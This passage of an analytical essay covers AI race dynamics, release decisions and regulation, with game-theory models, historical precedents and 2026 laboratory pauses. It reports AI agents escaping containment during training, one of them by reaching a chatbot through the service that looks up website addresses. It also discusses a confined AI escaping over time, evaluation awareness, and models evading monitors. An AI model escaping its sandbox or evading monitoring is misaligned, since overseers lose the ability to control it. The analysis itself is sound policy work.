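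Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the November study, METR had much more non-public data and the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything that METR's findings depended on.

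METR's interest is less obvious than Anthropic's. It needs companies to give it access, and a reviewer who is too harsh may not be invited back. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. But METR also has some reason to find AI dangerous, because it exists to assess dangerous AI.

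METR's severe published criticism of the report makes these objections less damaging. In February, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had already warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR can't stop a release even if it says that the safety case is inadequate.

### What the law requires

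Governments can, at least in principle, influence the decision to release a model. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

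The Act also requires technical documentation, which the authorities can request. It covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and the main design choices with the reasons for them. It must also state what the model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Here "parameters" may only mean settings that people choose, and "as applicable" gives developers wide discretion over what to explain. Read literally, the requirement would cover billions of weights, which no developer could explain.

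A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting a model's systemic risks and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case, and its statement of those conditions resembles Barrett and colleagues' tests of prediction and revision. Developers can meet this requirement with evidence from tests and safeguards.

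California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of those risks and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties.

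None of these laws requires a developer to explain how a model's weights produce its behaviour. The EU's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring come nearest to the nuclear principle. They require that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, which a person could largely learn from testing. The rules also give people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but only of the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome.

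A law requiring a full explanation of the weights would, for now, effectively ban every large model. A regulator could more realistically require the executive who signs a safety case to take the tests that Barrett and colleagues designed, with an outside expert planting the errors. This would show whether the person taking responsibility understood the argument for release, though it wouldn't make anyone understand the weights.

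## Whether curiosity or competition would override caution

Suppose an executive fails those tests and concludes that nobody at the company understands its new model well enough to release it. In the United States, as VandeHei and Allen point out, no federal agency or outside group of experts has to oversee these companies' work, so the company would have to hold the model back itself.

A company might not manage to wait until it understands an AI design well enough to judge it safe. A rival could be about to release something similar, or the company's own researchers could badly want to see what the model can do. The competitive pressure would end if the rivals dropped out or if the companies reached an agreement they trusted, but the researchers' curiosity could remain.

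### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than risk-taking does.

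Assume at first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

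s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Although no team wants a disaster, half of all races between two bitter rivals (e = 1) end in one when µ = 1, because s is 0.5. With five such teams, s falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

The model's most surprising result is that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. These are the risks for two bitter rivals when µ is 2:

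| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

Knowing that it is weak gives a team a reason to skimp on safety that it wouldn't have if it knew no team's capability, including its own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2, and would rather do that than lose. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3. Making capabilities public is usually riskier than each team knowing only its own, but the reverse holds when enmity (e) is low and skill (µ) counts for little. For two teams with e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 50% if no team knows any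 capabilities, which is still the safest case.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed it as a common yardstick (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such openness between bitter rivals would be a mistake. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, and real laboratories can hardly agree on a limit without knowing how close each of them is to it. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that coordination could let teams escape the race. Publishing the scores is therefore risky, but worthwhile if a limit follows.

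### A game for two laboratories

The race model assumes every team knows the danger exactly. A smaller game makes it easier to see what happens when they don't.

Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. Each can be cautious or hasty. A cautious winner's AI causes a disaster 5% of the time, and a hasty winner's AI does so 25% of the time. A hasty laboratory beats a cautious one 80% of the time, and if both work the same way, each wins half the time. After a disaster, nobody gets the prize and both laboratories suffer a loss.

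Let that cost be 50. If both are cautious, each can expect

½ × 95% × 100 − 5% × 50 = 47.5 − 2.5 = 45.

The other results follow in the same way:

| | Disaster costs each laboratory 50 | Disaster costs each laboratory 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 45 each | 37.5 each |
| One hasty, one cautious | 49.5 for the hasty one, 8.5 for the cautious one | 18 for the hasty one, −23 for the cautious one |
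| Both hasty | 25 each | −12.5 each |

When the loss from a disaster is set at 50, each laboratory does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 49.5 instead of 45 against a cautious rival, and 25 instead of 8.5 against a hasty one. Both laboratories therefore hurry and get 25, although both would have preferred the 45 they would get if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the American companies, none of which could supposedly risk slowing down alone.

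When a disaster costs 200, a laboratory that expects its rival to be cautious does better by being cautious too, with a payoff of 37.5 instead of 18. If it expects its rival to hurry, it still does better by hurrying, with −12.5 instead of −23. Mutual caution and mutual haste are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each laboratory expects of the other. Mutual caution becomes stable once a disaster costs about 78.

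So it matters whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In the two-laboratory game, a loss above about 460 would make caution the better choice even against a hasty rival.

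*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. A small change to the two-laboratory game can produce half of that result. As it stands, a cautious laboratory facing a hasty one lowers the risk of disaster from 25% to 21%, because it sometimes wins. If the hasty laboratory always won, its rival's caution wouldn't lower the risk at all, so the rival would have no reason to slow down alone, however large the disaster would be. Mutual caution could still be stable, but only between laboratories that trusted each other.

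### One optimist is enough

Now suppose both laboratories agree that a disaster would mean a loss of 200, but one of them believes that hasty work carries a risk of only 10%. If its rival is cautious, that laboratory expects 54 from hurrying and 37.5 from caution. If its rival hurries, it expects 25 from hurrying and 1 from caution. It therefore hurries whatever its rival does.

The other laboratory still believes the risk is 25% and would much prefer that both were cautious. But it sees that its rival will hurry, so it hurries too and expects to lose 12.5. One laboratory's optimism is enough to make both hurry, and that optimism can be mild, since any risk estimate below about 17% has the same effect.

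Nobody today can measure such a risk well enough to determine whether it is 10% or 25%. Even the clean audit in the earlier example left a risk of either 2.3% or 7.6%, which is a proportionally wider gap. A laboratory that stands to earn billions from a release will tend to find the lower figure persuasive, and it can do so without lying because the evidence is consistent with both.

Better understanding could therefore lead the laboratories to slow down without a treaty, by convincing the optimist that the danger is real. It could also lead them to speed up. If the true risk is 10%, the better-informed laboratories will both hurry, and one race in ten will end in disaster.

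### Ten careful groups and one mistake

Take away the prize, so that every group wants only what is best for everyone. Caution can still fail. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups that can each take some step alone, such as releasing a modified organism or publishing a dangerous discovery. Each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do harm, and each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

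1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten groups are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For 30 groups it is 96%. The group with the most favourable estimate makes the decision, even though the groups aren't reckless and their estimates may be right on average. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought that a few "could do little harm" and brought them in. They went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

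More groups will probably become able to build a dangerous AI. OpenAI writes that the capabilities of its models "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories", because other developers' models, including open ones, will get closer to today's frontier.

How much the curse matters depends on who decides. If the ten groups let one group decide for all of them, the chance of a mistake falls from 65% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as obeying the tallest person, would help. If the groups vote and go ahead only when at least six agree, the chance falls to about 1 in 6,800. Groups that can't communicate could each ask what they would think if they learned that all the others had decided against going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues say a group can accept the collective decision while keeping its own opinion.

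These figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. AI companies use similar tests and interpretability tools, so if one misses a flaw, the others may well miss it too. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of going ahead wrongly would be 10% under any of these rules, so there would be no curse and a vote wouldn't reduce the risk.

An obvious objection is that people who defied their peers have brought about much progress. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They accept that following their principle might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that it would have done harm. This is a serious objection to a general rule, but it is much weaker for a step that nobody can undo. A government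 can recover from a leak, but the benefits of many bold experiments may not make up for one that ends in catastrophe.

### Reading a message from the stars

The curse explains how caution can fail when many groups have to agree. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) describes a case with only one group and no competitors.

Astronomers receive a long message from extraterrestrials. The senders first say that they are friends and have attached a galactic library, an AI that will learn our language and answer questions. Instructions for running it follow. A small group within a government keeps the message secret and, out of curiosity, decides to examine it with the utmost care. The group builds a computer in a box on the Moon to run the code, with remote-controlled fusion bombs to end the experiment at any time.

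The researchers have to run the AI and talk to it to get any benefit from it. Printing the message and reading it isn't practical, because a compressed message could take billions of steps to unpack. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. That seems a reasonable trade, but there is no clear point at which to stop trading. If the cure turned out to be a blueprint for microscopic robots, the researchers would have to decide whether to build something they didn't understand. A guard with a dying daughter might make a private deal with the AI. If news of the cure leaked, the public might demand the AI's release.

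Hippke and Learned argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually be free. At 1% a year, an escape becomes more likely than not after 69 years. But this assumes the chance doesn't shrink. If the keepers learned enough each year to halve it, starting from 1%, the total chance of escape would never exceed 2%. Long-term confinement therefore depends on whether people come to understand the AI faster than they give in to it.

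They conclude that nobody can make such a message safe with certainty, so people must either destroy it or take the risk. They still "strongly encourage" reading it, because they believe the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. It is hard to see how they know the risk is small, since they also write that the technical risks are impossible to assess beforehand. The two scientists had worked out in detail how the experiment could end in human extinction, and they still wanted to run it. This doesn't prove how a government would act, but it is a good example of how people can remain curious after fully describing the danger.

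An AI company is better off than the Moon team in some ways. It chose the training data, it can train the model again, and it doesn't face an alien sender who may have intended the design to deceive. But it lacks the isolation of the Moon, because it connects its models to customers and the internet, often within weeks.

### Technically sweet

Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, made a well-known remark about scientific curiosity at his security hearing in 1954. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked.

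In 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do about it only after you have succeeded. He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers had opposed a crash programme to build one, on moral and technical grounds. His opposition faded after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951, partly because physicists now understood how to make the bomb work. Better understanding therefore weakened caution in this case. But competition may also have influenced him, because the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and the United States was in a race.

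The two motives are just as hard to separate in the story of Joseph Rotblat, which Bostrom and colleagues tell. In 1939 the Polish physicist realised that splitting uranium could lead to an enormously powerful explosion, and vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. Fear of a rival had overridden his caution, though curiosity had not. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

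Scientists have also checked for a possible catastrophe before running a test. In 1942, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which could set the atmosphere alight. Hans Bethe calculated that this couldn't happen, because the hot air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. The first test went ahead in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion under pessimistic assumptions in a fuller report dated 1946, but still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

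The physicists had one clearly defined danger and equations for it, which designers of AI models mostly lack. Even calculations like theirs can leave something out. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the expected 6 million or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. It is also unclear what the Manhattan Project would have done, in the middle of a war, if Bethe had answered "probably not".

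Biologists once paused research without knowing whether it was dangerous. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried about creating new disease-causing bacteria. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend the research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming. They would match the containment to the estimated danger of each experiment, and for some they would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In AI terms, this was a control argument, because scientists didn't have to understand exactly what a spliced bacterium would do if they could contain it.

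Asilomar is the more encouraging precedent, because it concerned a danger that nobody could calculate, but the conditions favoured restraint. The pause lasted well under a year and had a clear end. Most of the researchers depended on public funding, so the funders could enforce the guidelines. Very little money was at stake, since Genentech, the first major company to exploit the technique, did not exist until 1976. AI companies that paused in 2026 would have faced pressure from investors, customers and rivals to resume.

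### What the laboratories did in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for a general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. The restriction cost Anthropic sales, though it also brought publicity. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Caution had delayed the general release of a model of this class by about two months and led Anthropic to add safeguards.

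OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. The company was acting on something close to a judgment that it did not understand the models well enough. It wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

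OpenAI slowed Astra partly because of an earlier commitment. On 7 August it had determined that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy. Fortune (2026) reports that the policy committed the company to pausing development at this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. Companies can therefore slow down on their own, at least briefly, which counts against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma.

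OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after that determination. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written two days earlier that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this".

Then, on 20 September, another agent escaped during training. It was working on a search task without internet access and found it could reach a public chatbot through the service that looks up website addresses. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the security improvements announced in August had been insufficient. Some had worked, however. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reached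 human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the agent escaped. The company seems genuinely willing to stop, but a month earlier it had wrongly judged that it was safe to start again.

The same newspaper reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its own incidents, and suspended non-essential training. But the companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

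A delayed release also does not protect anyone from what a model does inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) cites Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who told reporters that laboratories run new models internally before much safety testing and sometimes with safeguards switched off. OpenAI has said it intentionally left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In the race model, too, the danger comes from building the AI, whether or not anyone sells it.

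So companies have shown real restraint, some of it expensive. But the pauses lasted weeks, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. A visible incident or a dangerous capability usually prompted the pauses. Except for OpenAI's largest run, there is little sign that a company stopped simply because it could not explain its model.

### Limits without a referee

Many people inside the AI companies want someone outside them to be able to slow development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to do so, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). VandeHei and Allen report that by then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all called in writing for regulation, and the US government had twice in five weeks restricted or delayed access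 to frontier models.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Rival laboratories would therefore be agreeing to hold back when they don't understand their models well enough. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

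In the two-laboratory game with a disaster cost of 50, a laboratory always does better by being hasty if there is no penalty for causing a disaster. A fine of 26 on the laboratory that causes the disaster is enough to make mutual caution stable, because against a cautious rival, a hasty laboratory causes a disaster 20% of the time and a cautious one only 2.5% of the time. This assumes that the company survives to pay the fine and that a court can tell who was responsible.

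Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. It is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't count.

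In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capabilities among open models with the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If this carried over to the leading laboratories, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

Apart from its effect on speed, a cap might make models easier to monitor, because models tend to do more unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls. But if Kaplan is right that laboratories would turn to more reinforcement learning, models might also get better at controlling what they write, which could make monitoring less reliable.

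Others would rather limit computing power, which outsiders can check more easily. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of operations used in training, verify the cap by tracking AI chips, and prohibit dangerous research. Verification helps in the version of the game where both caution and haste are stable, because a laboratory that can see its rival being cautious has no reason to hurry. But the cap would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most recent progress, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

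In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that it would make today's AI illegal, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A ban suits a danger that nobody can measure, because laboratories don't have to agree on whether the risk is 10% or 25%. Companies also wouldn't have to enforce caution on themselves.

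But an American law would bind only those within its jurisdiction. A worldwide ban would need the other leading AI powers to join, and Bostrom and colleagues' formula also applies when any one party can block an action. If ten governments can each veto a good treaty, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 65% chance of failing.
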